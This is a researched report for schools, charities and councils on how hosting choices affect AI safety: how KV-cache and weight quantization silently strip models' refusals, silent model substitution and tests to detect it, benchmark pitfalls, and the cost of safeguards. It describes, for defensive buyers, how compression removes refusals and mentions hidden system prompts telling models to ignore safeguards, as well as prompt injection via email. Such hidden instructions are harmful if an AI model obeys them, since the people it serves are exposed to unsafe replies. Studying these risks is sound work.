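A school can choose a model with good safety results and still get less safe replies than those results suggest, because the company that runs the model also makes decisions that affect safety. This host may be the developer, a cloud service or a reseller. It decides how precisely to store the model's numbers, which filters to apply and when to replace the model, and it can change any of these without changing the model's name. Buyers can detect some changes with tests that cost a few cents, but these tests only check whether the service has changed or differs from what the host says it is, not whether it is safe.

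### One name, many services

*API-TAIL* lists 21 services that offered the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B through OpenRouter. Ten stored its weights at 8 bits, three at 4 bits and two at 16 bits, and six didn't state a precision. One service documented adding its own system prompt, the instructions a model reads before the user's message. A buyer comparing only names and prices would have treated all 21 as the same product, although a 4-bit copy can refuse requests much more or less often than the original.

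A host can also use filters to block a request before the model answers it, or to withhold the answer. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, distinguishes these blocks from refusals that the model writes. It found no sign of working filters in any of the open models it tested, while the commercial services had robust ones. A charity that downloads an open model may therefore have to supply its own filters.

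A refusal rate may reflect the service through which people use a model more than the model itself. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave biology requests to 18 leading models and concluded that the differences it found are best attributed to how users access a model, not to the model's weights. Almost all the outright refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, which suggests a standard policy response. The same model might refuse less often through another host.

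System prompts can change suddenly. In 2025, altered system prompts reached users of the chatbot Grok on X three times. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), Grok's developer blamed rogue employees for two incidents and a bad update for the third.

Hosts also replace or update models without telling every customer. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, checked 53 services every day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight, a rate of about 2.4 changes per service per year. One of these changes, which the host Together AI had announced in its public change log, sent requests for Mistral-7B to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. The earlier study, which monitored 189 services for more than four months, found about 2.2 changes per service per year at the host Fireworks and 0.8 at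 Chutes. A change can improve safety, but the test results a school read before signing a contract may no longer apply.

Some changes are accidental. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's systems degraded Claude's replies for weeks before anyone identified them. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

A host may also send only some requests to another model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* notes that a busy host might do this to spread its load, which can be well meant but still changes what the customer gets. Suppose a host sends 10% of a homework tutor's conversations to a small model that mishandles them five times as often as the advertised one. The tutor will mishandle 40% more conversations than if the advertised model handled them all. A school that tries 20 conversations will reach the small model only twice on average, and has a 12% chance of never reaching it.

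### The model's working memory

A host can weaken a model's refusals without changing its weights. At each layer, or stage of its calculation, a model turns every token in the conversation into two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. To write the next token, it compares a third list, the query, with the earlier keys to calculate how much each token matters, then takes a weighted average of the tokens' values. It stores the keys and values in a key-value cache, or KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token.

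The cache can take up a great deal of memory. In a model with 32 layers that stores 1,024 numbers for the keys and 1,024 for the values at each layer, the sums at 16 bits (two bytes) per number are:

- One token: 32 × 2,048 × 2 bytes = about 131,000 bytes
- One conversation of 8,000 tokens: about 1 GB
- 100 such conversations at once: about 105 GB

At four bits per number, the 100 conversations need about 26 GB, so the host can serve far more customers with the same hardware. *SAW-INT4* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Together AI, calls this memory a major bottleneck.

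At ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Xu and colleagues presented an audit of how this compression affects safety. They tested eleven models, with 3.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 1,894 prompts, rounding only the cache and leaving the weights at 16 bits. Their main measure was the share of originally refused prompts that a model complied with once its cache was rounded.

With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals. Its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by only 3%, so a host that checked only perplexity would have missed the damage. Qwen-2.5-7B started to fail at six bits, but any quality check would catch that failure because the model's perplexity rose 1,803-fold.

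No number of bits was safe for every model. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at three bits and 91.8% at two, while Qwen lost 90.3% at four. Even eight bits can be too few in some formats. When Xu and colleagues ran Qwen on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, it lost 30.3% of its refusals with one 8-bit format and 7.1% with another. It lost only 0.2% in a simulation with evenly spaced 8-bit values.

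As with quantized weights, the damage comes from rounding numbers of very different sizes on one scale. A channel is one position in a key or value list. If a channel with a narrow range shares a scale with a much wider one, the narrow channel's values may all round to the same number. If the model's refusals depend on that channel, the model can stop refusing while still writing good ordinary text.

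### A 35-minute check

Xu and colleagues also devised a check that takes about 35 minutes on a graphics processor and doesn't retrain the model. It has four steps:

1. Round the cache of one layer at a time, and use at least 50 harmful prompts to find the layer where rounding removes the most refusals.
2. Count how many other layers are also sensitive.
3. At the most sensitive layer, compare one shared scale with a separate scale for each channel. Twenty prompts are usually enough.
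4. Choose a repair: keep the sensitive layers at 16 bits, give each group of 64 channels its own scale, or do both.

For Mistral-7B, rounding the most sensitive layer with a shared scale removed 34.2% of refusals. Separate scales reduced that loss by 76.9%, to about 7.9% of refusals, suggesting that finer scales would help. The table shows the results of the recommended repairs when the whole cache was compressed.

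| Model | Bits in the cache | Refusals lost before repair | Refusals lost after repair | Extra cache memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 90.3% | 1.9% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 91.8% | 2.7% | about 3% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 51.6% | 7.6% | about 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 43.8% | 6.9% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 15.2% | 7.3% | about 3% |

The repair worked worst on Mistral-7B, where the damage was hardest to notice, and the model still lost 7.3% of its refusals. The conference abstract reports 0% to 7% extra memory, but Phi-3.5-mini needed 47%.

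Most of the eleven models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be more or less fragile. In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou use the same data to argue that where refusals are encoded in a model depends on how its developer trained it after the initial training, not on its architecture. If they are right, each new release needs its own safety check.

Only someone who controls the cache can run the check or make the repair, so a school that uses a hosted product can do neither. A refugee charity that hosts its own model can probably avoid the problem more simply by leaving the cache at 16 bits, because it has few conversations at once.

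### How many queries does it take to catch a substitution?

Researchers have developed cheap tests for customers who suspect that a host has replaced or altered a model. The test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. When asked repeatedly to pick a number, a letter or a colour, a model gives some answers more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. The test asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with those from the official service.

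Researchers tried this test with 16 models, each posing as every other one. For the four models reported in detail, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time with 250 requests. With 50 requests, it was right about 98% of the time for DeepSeek's model and 92% for a GLM model. But a host that recognises the questions could pass by sending them to the real model, and a harmless change of settings can cause a false alarm.

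If a host replaces only some replies, the customer needs a different test, such as the one in *API-TAIL* described earlier. That test corrects for the host's temperature setting, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 ordinary services. More requests help with difficult cases. When an older release of the same Qwen model wrote 10% of the short replies, the test caught one host's version 33% of the time with 200 requests and 62% of the time with 400.

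Chauvin and colleagues detect changes to a model over time by looking for prompts where it is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two words. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, so a few repeated requests will reveal the change.

| What the customer wants to know | Requests | Cost | What the customer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is another model answering every request? | 250, after 5,000 to the official service | 0.3 to 4.8 cents, after 6 to 96 cents | Access to the official service |
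| Is another model answering some requests? | 200 to 400 | Under 16 cents for 200, plus a few minutes on a graphics processor | The advertised model's weights |
| Has the service changed since the last check? | 15 per check, after a search that usually takes fewer than 1,500 | About 52 cents a year for hourly checks | Ordinary access |

Monitoring is even cheaper if a service provides the probabilities of the words it generates. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly checks using these probabilities cost 14 cents a year, but only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter provide them.

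A service can pass these tests and still run at lower precision than the customer expects. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), none of the methods reliably detected 8-bit copies of a Gemma and a Mistral model. That gap is minor because 8-bit copies usually behave much like the original. A more serious gap is that services with 4-bit weights passed *API-TAIL* on short replies. The tests are better at finding hidden instructions. The 2025 study detected every hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safeguards.

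The price of the queries is rarely an obstacle, but someone has to write the software and interpret the results. Checking who runs a service is easier. Zhang and colleagues audited unofficial resellers and found that individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of the 17 services, and that four had shut down by the time of writing. A charity can rule out most such sellers by asking for a registered company name and a written contract.

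### Are free tiers less safe?

Many teachers and aid workers use free AI tools, so it matters if free access is less safe than paid access to the same model. Failure-First's *Safety as a Paid Feature* (2026) makes this claim in its title, but its evidence is weak. The project gave the same harmful requests to free and paid versions of seven models, and the free version complied more often in five of the seven pairs. If neither version were safer, the free one would still comply more often in at least five pairs about 23% of the time.

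| Model | Free tier complied | Paid tier complied | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 0.004 |
| Devstral | 37.5% | 0% | 0.031 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 36.1% | 77.8% | 0.006 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the tiers were equally safe. DeepSeek's gap is large, but it comes from 18 prompts, and GPT-OSS-120B has a large gap in the opposite direction. Failure-First initially found that Llama 3.3-70B was much less safe on the free tier, but withdrew that finding because many of the paid tier's apparent refusals were error messages. The corrected difference was 8.9 percentage points and not statistically significant.

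The project suggests that free tiers may use more quantization, shorter system prompts or fewer filters, but this couldn't be checked without access to the services' internals. Random variation also makes results from small samples less reliable. *The Instability of Safety* found that 6.7% to 12.0% of prompts got highly unstable decisions when only the random seed and temperature changed.

The comparison covers services that developers connect to their own software, so it doesn't show whether a free ChatGPT account is less safe than a paid one. Charities have better reasons to be careful with free accounts, such as what happens to client files that staff paste into them.

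### What can a deployer add to a cheap model?

A deployer that can't change its model can still add protections around it. The cheapest is a better system prompt, which greatly reduced failures in the simulated conversations with teenagers described earlier. But instructions don't reliably restore the safety of a badly compressed model. Xu and colleagues found that, with a 2-bit cache, a safety prompt reduced Mistral-7B's loss of refusals by 35 percentage points but increased Qwen-2.5-7B's by 10.5 points.

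A filter model is a separate model that reads each message or reply and blocks or flags the dangerous ones. It can catch a harmful reply even when the main model fails to refuse, but it also makes mistakes. Xu and colleagues used WildGuard, an open filter model with seven billion parameters, to label replies in their audit, and it agreed with another filter model, Llama Guard 3, on 93.0% of them. At least one of the two must have been wrong on the other 7%. The audit used test prompts, many of them deliberately harmful, so the error rate on ordinary homework could be quite different.

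Narrowing an assistant's task removes some risks entirely. For example, instructions hidden in an email can't hijack a council assistant that can't open email. Even a partial restriction can help. Claude Haiku 5.5 was much harder to hijack when it used software tools than when it operated a computer through the screen. The tradeoff is that the council can't use the assistant for work that needs wider access.

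Retrieval means software finds relevant passages in a set of documents and gives them to the model along with the question. If a council limits retrieval to documents it has approved, the model will receive a tenant's question about an appeal deadline with the council's own page on appeals. This limit also gives attackers fewer places to hide instructions than letting the model search the web. The model can still misread the page, and the page can be out of date.

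Human review can catch mistakes that software misses, as it did when staff at the Austrian Red Cross found invented details in AI-written summaries. It suits a charity that drafts ten letters a day much better than an AI tutor that answers thousands of pupils. For the tutor, staff can review only the conversations that a filter flags. They may not do so until the morning after a pupil has used it, so the filter has to immediately hold back the flagged reply and show the pupil where to find help.

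Escalation passes the conversation to a person, as with the safeguarding alerts that the Department for Education expects in England. This may help a pupil in distress more than any improvement in the chatbot's wording, but only if someone has time to act on the alert.

### What would these safeguards cost in a year?

In the school district example, pupils have 200,000 conversations a year with an AI tutor. We assume that each conversation has ten exchanges, staff time costs $30 an hour, and the district uses GPT-6 Luna as both the tutor and the filter. Miao and colleagues give the model's price in September 2026 as $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens.

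| Safeguard | Work in a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 2 million checks, each reading 1,500 tokens and writing 10 | $310 |
| Retrieval | 2 million exchanges, each with 2,000 extra tokens of approved text | $400 |
| Staff review of flagged conversations | 1% of conversations, at three minutes each | $3,000 |
| **Total** | | **$3,710** |

The software costs $710, and staff time costs more than four times as much. Spending one minute reviewing each conversation would cost $100,000. These figures leave out the cost of setting up the safeguards and having someone on call in the evening.

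In the earlier example, the district could pay $10,000 more for a model that prevented six serious failures a year. If these safeguards also prevented six, they would cost about $618 per failure prevented, compared with $1,667 for the model. It is uncertain whether they could, because the catch rate and the 1% flag rate are both invented.

The flag rate affects the cost most. The break-even rate is about 3.1%, and at 5%, staff review alone would cost $15,000, so the district would do better to buy the safer model. Even at 1%, staff would read about 333 flagged conversations for each serious failure prevented, and they may stop reading carefully after so many false alarms. The district should therefore measure a filter's false alarms on its own pupils' ordinary conversations before deciding that a cheap model with a filter is better value.

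### Can a buyer repair a vendor's model from outside?

All these safeguards work around a model that the buyer can't change. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem with early warning systems. These systems, which aren't chatbots, predict which students are likely to drop out so that advisers can contact them. The researchers used records of 168,550 students at a public college in Ontario, Canada. They couldn't experiment on the vendor's system, so they built a replica and treated it as if a contract barred them from looking inside or retraining it.

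They then tried six published methods for making the predictions fairer. The table shows how three of them changed the share of students the system predicted would succeed. These students don't get a call from an adviser.

| Method | Domestic students | International students | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness fix | 75.6% | 91.6% | 16.0 points |
| Change borderline predictions in favour of the smaller group | 71.3% | 92.1% | 20.8 points |
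| Correct predictions that seem biased against the smaller group | 75.6% | 95.6% | 20.0 points |
| Set a separate threshold for each group | 47.0% | 43.6% | 3.4 points |

Two methods widened the gap because they treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. The system already predicted success more often for international students, the smaller group, than for other students. The second of these methods also raised the share of struggling international students whom the system missed, from 56.3% to 77.3%. Separate thresholds nearly closed the gap, but only by flagging more than half of all students, far more than the advisers could contact.

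Knowing more about the students helped somewhat. When McConvey and colleagues set the first method to favour domestic students instead, the gap narrowed to 8.6 points. This made the overall figures look fairer, but the system then missed 49.9% of struggling domestic students, up from 43.8%, so more students who needed help went without it.

The numbers come from one college and a replica, so they may not apply to a real vendor's product. The study also tested only adjustments to finished predictions, and a school that deploys a chatbot can often do more, such as rewrite its instructions or restrict its task. But a chatbot filter can likewise reduce one kind of error while increasing another. If a filter that blocks more harmful replies also blocks pupils who describe abuse in plain words, the chatbot will give fewer harmful replies, but those pupils will lose help. The researchers could detect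 such shifts because the college's records showed how each student fared. A school that looks only at what its filter blocks can't tell which pupils were denied help.

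## Can buyers without technical staff judge the tradeoff?

Buyers without technical staff can judge part of the tradeoff. A council can ask a chatbot a few dozen well-chosen questions to find out whether it gives residents wrong advice. But the council can't tell a model that fails badly once in 2,500 conversations from one that does so once in 10,000, and most experts couldn't either on the same budget.

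To judge the tradeoff, a buyer has to learn which model a product uses, find and understand evidence of its safety, apply that evidence to the buyer's own users, and weigh the result against the price. A city employee may obtain a test result without knowing whether it is good, and a teacher who recognises a bad answer may not know how common such answers are.

### What vendors disclose

The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, wrote a form called the AI FactSheet to help with the first two steps. Vendors answer 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data, performance and intended use. More than 300 public bodies use the form. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies.

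Two researchers scored the 39 forms on a three-point scale. Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 forms getting the top score. Twenty-two forms got the lowest score for their information on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

Vendors covered performance just as poorly. In 21 of the forms they gave no results, although in 18 of those they mentioned some way of measuring performance. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but a council couldn't tell from that whether the test questions concerned parking permits or housing appeals, or who decided which answers were right. No vendor reported results on a public dataset, so buyers couldn't compare vendors' figures.

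Many vendors treat the form as marketing, partly because the coalition keeps completed forms in a public, searchable registry, where a form may be the first thing a customer reads about a product. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Another answered the performance question by citing a 70% to 90% cut in the time it takes to write a report. That figure matters to a busy agency, but it doesn't show whether the reports are correct. Some buyers encourage this approach. A city finance specialist said they didn't care how the AI worked, only how it solved the problem.

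Vendors that describe their methods in detail to a US government agency also risk revealing them to competitors, who can use public records laws to obtain what the vendors wrote. Other vendors can't answer questions about training because they built their product on another company's model and don't know how it was trained. Several people suggested adding a list of common models for vendors to choose from, which would at least give buyers a model name to look up.

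When the forms tell them too little, agencies often rely on security certificates such as SOC 2 or ISO standards. An outside auditor has done the checking, so the buyer only has to see whether the vendor has the certificate. The certificates are useful evidence of how a company protects data but, like the data agreements that school districts sign, they don't show how its model behaves. Kuehnert and colleagues point to the lack of comparable certification for a model's behaviour, its biases or its suitability for a particular job.

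They still think the forms are worth having, because a weak answer can lead to a useful conversation. One vendor wrote that it handled bias through mandatory human review. A buyer without technical training can ask who does the reviewing, how much they review and what they have found. A privacy specialist at one agency said a vendor had given honest but imperfect answers because it trusted the agency not to use them against it.

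This argument is plausible, but the study didn't track whether agencies that asked more questions bought safer products. Most interviewees had chosen to take part in the coalition's work, so these vendors may be more open than others, and these buyers more careful. The forms covered many kinds of AI, including tools that detect run-down buildings, so the figures don't describe chatbots alone.

### Understanding the answer

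Even when a vendor supplies a number, buyers can have trouble interpreting it. A privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked vendors for their R-squared value but didn't know how to tell whether it was good. R-squared is the share of the variation in an outcome that a model's predictions account for. A value of 0.6 might be impressive for predicting which students will drop out but poor for predicting how much water a building will use, so no single pass mark would suit every purchase.

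City employees wanted clear thresholds, but the existing guidance leaves each city to set its own. This allows for cities accepting different levels of risk, but the employees who asked for help still have to do the hardest part of the job themselves. Some vendors also refused to give separate accuracy figures for different groups of people. Without those figures, a council can't tell whether a system with high average accuracy works poorly for, say, residents who speak Somali.

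### Can published benchmarks replace expertise?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the results. In principle, with a benchmark, a small charity can rely on the expertise of the people who wrote the test. But the charity still has to choose the right benchmark, and a benchmark's name doesn't reliably indicate what it measures.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same kind of safety often ranked the models quite differently. The rankings from BBQ, a well-known bias test, were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias test that developers report for commercial models, so a buyer who compares bias scores may be comparing how well the models reason.

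The choice of benchmark can change which model looks safest. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on three tests of agent safety. The table shows four of the models, scored from 0 to 1, where higher is safer.

| Model | Resisting hidden instructions (InjecAgent) | Not completing harmful tasks (AgentHarm) | Recognising safe behaviour as safe (R-Judge) |
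|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| o3-mini | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

A council that chose a model for an email-reading agent by AgentHarm scores alone would pick Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best score of all 18 models. But on InjecAgent, hidden instructions hijacked that model in 68% of the tests that produced a valid result. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a weak model may look safe partly because it is bad at the task.

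The scoring rule can mislead buyers too. R-Judge shows a model 571 records of what agents did and asks which were unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, and 52.7% of its warnings are correct because that is the share of unsafe records in the test:

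F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

Five of the 21 models with valid results had lower F1 scores than a useless program, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A buyer who saw only the F1 scores would have ranked the useless program above them.

Some safety scores mostly reflect how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined models' results on 12 capability tests into one score and compared it with their results on safety tests. MT-Bench, which measures how well replies match human preferences, had a 79% correlation with the capability score. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so MT-Bench behaved much like another capability test.

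If a school district scores bids with 40 points for function and 20 for safety, but its safety test mainly measures capability, it is in effect giving function up to 60 points. A more capable, expensive model could then get the highest safety score without responding any better to a pupil in distress.

Not every safety test has this problem. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures agents' tendency towards dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality. In Wang and colleagues' study, R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge under one measure and 0.16 under the measure in the table. A buyer would need to know which measure a vendor had used, but few would think to ask.

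Benchmarks also become less useful over time, as the best models' scores get too close to tell apart. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found that 29 of the 60 widely used benchmarks they studied were highly or very highly saturated in this way. Keeping the questions secret didn't seem to prevent saturation, but benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. They compared only the top five models on each test, so a saturated benchmark might still reveal that a cheap model is very weak, but it can't help a buyer choose between two good ones.

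Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant shortcomings in how they measure risk. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a real decision, and scored 26 benchmarks on how well their makers guarded against them. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, averaged 74 out of 100, but got only 51 for how fully it covers what it claims to test. BBQ averaged 49. AILuminate was the only benchmark to get credit for studying how potential users would understand its results. However, the scores depend on expert judgement, and AILuminate and the rating system share an author.

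Professionals don't treat benchmarks as a substitute for their own testing. *More than Marketing?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 people who work on AI research, products or policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but few treated a score as proof that a model was good enough. One software developer had "never seen someone launch or not launch" because of a benchmark score. A bad score was more likely to rule a model out than a good score was to get it approved. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports interviews with five people who make safety benchmarks. They described a tension between what the tests are meant to do and how useful they are for judging real products.

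A small buyer can use benchmarks to rule out a model that does very poorly on a relevant test. This takes much less expertise than deciding whether a model that scores 94% is meaningfully safer than one that scores 91%.

### Do people notice wrong answers?

A buyer who distrusts published scores can try the product, but people aren't naturally good at judging what an AI system tells them. In *Procuring Public-Sector AI*, a guide for local governments, Eslami, Heidari and colleagues (2025) warn that people tend to rely too much on AI output even when it is wrong or makes no sense, and that many workers give AI more authority than it deserves. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment in which people were paid to predict a chatbot's choices in problems involving risk, patience and fairness, and misjudged them. Both sources give reason for caution,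 but neither measures how often a teacher or council officer would miss a dangerous reply.

A tester's knowledge of the subject probably matters more than technical skill. New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions. In March 2024, the news site The Markup reported that it had told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and shops they could refuse cash, all of which are illegal in the city.

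The journalists found the chatbot's errors by asking plain questions, without jailbreaks or special software. A shop owner who asked the same questions might have believed the answers, because people usually ask a chatbot about a rule when they don't know it. But a city employee who enforces the rule would have seen the mistake at once.

### How many questions are enough?

One serious error can be enough to reject a chatbot, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it is safe. A model that fails on 1% of prompts has about a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row (0.99^300). After 300 prompts with no failures, a buyer can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, but not that it is much lower. In the earlier example of a school district whose pupils have 20,000 sensitive conversations a year, a 1% rate would mean 200 failures.

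Comparing two models takes more prompts. If their true failure rates are *p* and *q*, the number needed for each model is roughly:

7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

The multiplier 7.85 gives the buyer an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the models are equally safe. For failure rates of 2% and 4%, the buyer needs 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,140 prompts per model. The table adds the cost of staff reading every reply from both models, at one minute per reply and $30 an hour.

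| True failure rates | Prompts for each model | Cost of reading the replies |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | about 80 | $80 |
| 2% and 4% | about 1,140 | $1,140 |
| 0.01% and 0.04% | about 43,600 | $43,600 |

The last row uses the failure rates from the school district example. The district would have to spend $43,600 on reading replies to decide whether to pay $10,000 more for the safer model. It would do better to buy the safer model without the test, or to spend the money on something else.

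A buyer can make a small test more informative by choosing hard questions. If one model fails on 20% of hard questions and another fails on 40%, testing each on about 80 will usually reveal the difference. But the model that does better on hard questions may not be safer in ordinary use. The test also has to include a range of questions, because asking the same one 80 times reveals little about how a model handles others.

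Published tests can also be too small to separate similar models. SimpleSafetyTests, which Stanford AIMS lists with results for 81 models, has only 100 prompts. If one model gives safe replies to 98 of them and another to 95, the gap could easily be due to chance. With scores this high, the gap would have to be about five points before a buyer should take it seriously.

### Where local staff have the advantage

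A housing officer knows which questions a town's residents ask and what the right answers are. Laboratories can run thousands of prompts, but they lack this local knowledge. Suppose the council's staff collect 50 questions that they answered last month, put them to the assistant and compare its replies with the correct ones. If the assistant gets one in ten of such questions wrong, the test has a 99.5% chance of exposing at least one error. Checking the replies would take less than an hour at a minute each.

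Council staff know the deadline for appealing against their council's decisions, which a general benchmark is unlikely to include. They also know which mistakes matter. If an assistant says the library closes at six instead of five, someone wastes a trip, but if it gets an appeal deadline wrong by a day, someone could lose their home. A benchmark that only counts correct answers would give both errors the same weight.

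Several of the people interviewed for *More than Marketing?* found public benchmarks too far removed from what their customers did, so some wrote their own tests. One company's chief technology officer preferred to have people check the output by hand, because the differences that mattered were too subtle for an automated score to capture.

The same approach can work in schools and charities. A school's safeguarding lead knows how a worried 14-year-old might hint at a problem without naming it, and can judge whether the model's reply would help. A caseworker at a refugee charity can tell when a letter to a landlord reveals too much, and a colleague who speaks Arabic can check whether the model's advice is as good in Arabic as in English.

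Local knowledge helps less with failures that someone causes on purpose. A council officer may know the rules for parking permits well but not know how an attacker would hide instructions in an email. The officer could try a few obvious tricks, but an agent that resists them may still fail against a skilled attacker. For prompt injection and jailbreaks, buyers have to rely more on outside tests, even though those tests are hard to interpret.

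### Deciding what safety is worth

A buyer that knows one product is safer and costs more still has to decide whether to pay the difference. Experiments on such choices offer some help, but the participants were either officials considering purchases other than AI or members of the public considering AI for their own use.

In two experiments, public officials cared about more than a low price. In *What Are the Priorities of Bureaucrats?*, Tukiainen, Blesse and colleagues (2024) asked more than 900 procurement officials in Finland and Germany to choose between possible outcomes of a purchase. The officials wanted above all to avoid suppliers that had performed badly before. They also tried to avoid unexpectedly high prices but didn't seek out low ones. Lerusse and Van de Walle ran a similar experiment on waste collection with municipal managers in Belgium and repeated it in Norway, Germany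 and Estonia. Price remained crucial, but the managers appeared willing to pay more for better environmental and social standards.

These results suggest that many officials would pay more for a safer AI product if they could recognise one. The results may overstate how much more, because officials in an experiment aren't spending a real budget.

Members of the public also value some kinds of safety. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, showed 102 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with labels for data security and privacy. Participants would pay a larger premium for a larger difference in protection. They trusted a product with no label about as much as one with a middling label. A vendor with poor security would therefore have a reason to leave its product unlabelled.

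*Demand for Conversational AI* (Ash, Capozza and Galletta), a survey of 1,989 people in the United States, found that making a chatbot free sharply increased interest in it, although privacy also affected people's choices. This may help explain why staff at charities with no AI policy use free accounts.

How much people will pay for an AI tool may also have little to do with the harm it could cause. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people would pay a median of $8.99 a month for help with work but only $2 for mental health and emotional support, where a bad reply can be especially dangerous. People who trusted AI more were more likely to pay something, but trust didn't reliably predict how much. A product that seems trustworthy could therefore win customers without being safer.

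Stated amounts like these can differ from what people would really spend. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) uses a stricter method, in which people bid their own experimental money for the chance to use an AI tool and earn 50 cents if they complete a task. The bids still measure only what the tool is worth to the bidder. Buyers for schools and charities have to judge how much a failure would harm a pupil or client, so they can't settle the question by asking what they would pay to use the tool themselves.

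The officials' strongest preference is to avoid suppliers with a bad record, a sensible rule that needs no technical knowledge. But the rule is hard to apply to AI because many vendors are new, models change during a contract and many failures never become public. Other cities could learn from New York's chatbot only because journalists tested it and published the results.

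## What helps such buyers choose better?

Small buyers would probably gain most if experts tested AI products once on behalf of many institutions and published the results. Binding safety standards could also help if someone other than the vendor checks whether products meet them. None of the studies and proposals below measured whether a remedy led schools, charities or agencies to buy safer AI, so the case for each remedy rests mostly on how it should work and on experience in other fields.

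| Remedy | How it could help | Who runs it | Cost to a small institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum standards | Remove unsafe products from sale | Governments | Nothing directly, but vendors may raise prices |
| Ratings and certificates | Supply information | Non-profits, industry bodies, governments | Staff time to check what a rating covers |
| Shared testing and purchasing | Share expertise and bargaining power | Groups of public bodies, states, funders | Staff time and perhaps a share of the bill |
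| Contract terms | Make vendors disclose changes and pay for some harm | The buyer, ideally with a shared template | Legal advice, or a few hours with a template |
| Discounts and free offers | Lower the price of a safer product | Developers, vendors, donors | Little at first, perhaps full price later |

### England's standards for AI in schools

A minimum standard spares a head teacher from judging how safe a product is. The Department for Education's standards cover several of the weaknesses described earlier. Suppliers should test every new version or model before release, and filters should work in multiple languages and throughout a conversation. The company that sells to the school is responsible for making sure the underlying model meets the standards, even if another company made that model.

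But the standards are guidance, so a vendor that ignores them can still sell to schools. In April 2026, a minister said only that the department "continues to encourage industry" to comply, according to Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education* (2026). In *UK government declines to introduce edtech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*, the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, criticised the government's refusal to set enforceable rules.

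For now, vendors judge their own compliance. Nine days after the January update, Teachmate (2026), which sells an AI platform for teachers, published a table of how it meets each standard. Two of its executives had helped the department develop the standards, so they probably understood them well, but they were still assessing their own product. Urquhart's *How our AI tools exceed the DfE's latest safety standards* makes a similar declaration for Oak National Academy, which provides lesson materials. In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies (2026) welcomed the update but suspected that many tools in schools didn't yet meet it.

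Independent audits give some reason to doubt vendors' assurances. The EDDS Institute told Parliament's Education Committee that it audited ten widely used education platforms in late 2025. Vendors typically had policies that promised compliance, but several couldn't show basic safeguards such as cybersecurity testing or a completed assessment of data protection risks. The audits took place before the January update, the evidence omits the vendors' names and the number that failed each check, and the institute has an interest in promoting audits. But the institute makes a specific criticism, that a reviewer who reads only a vendor's documents won't notice when promised safeguards are missing.

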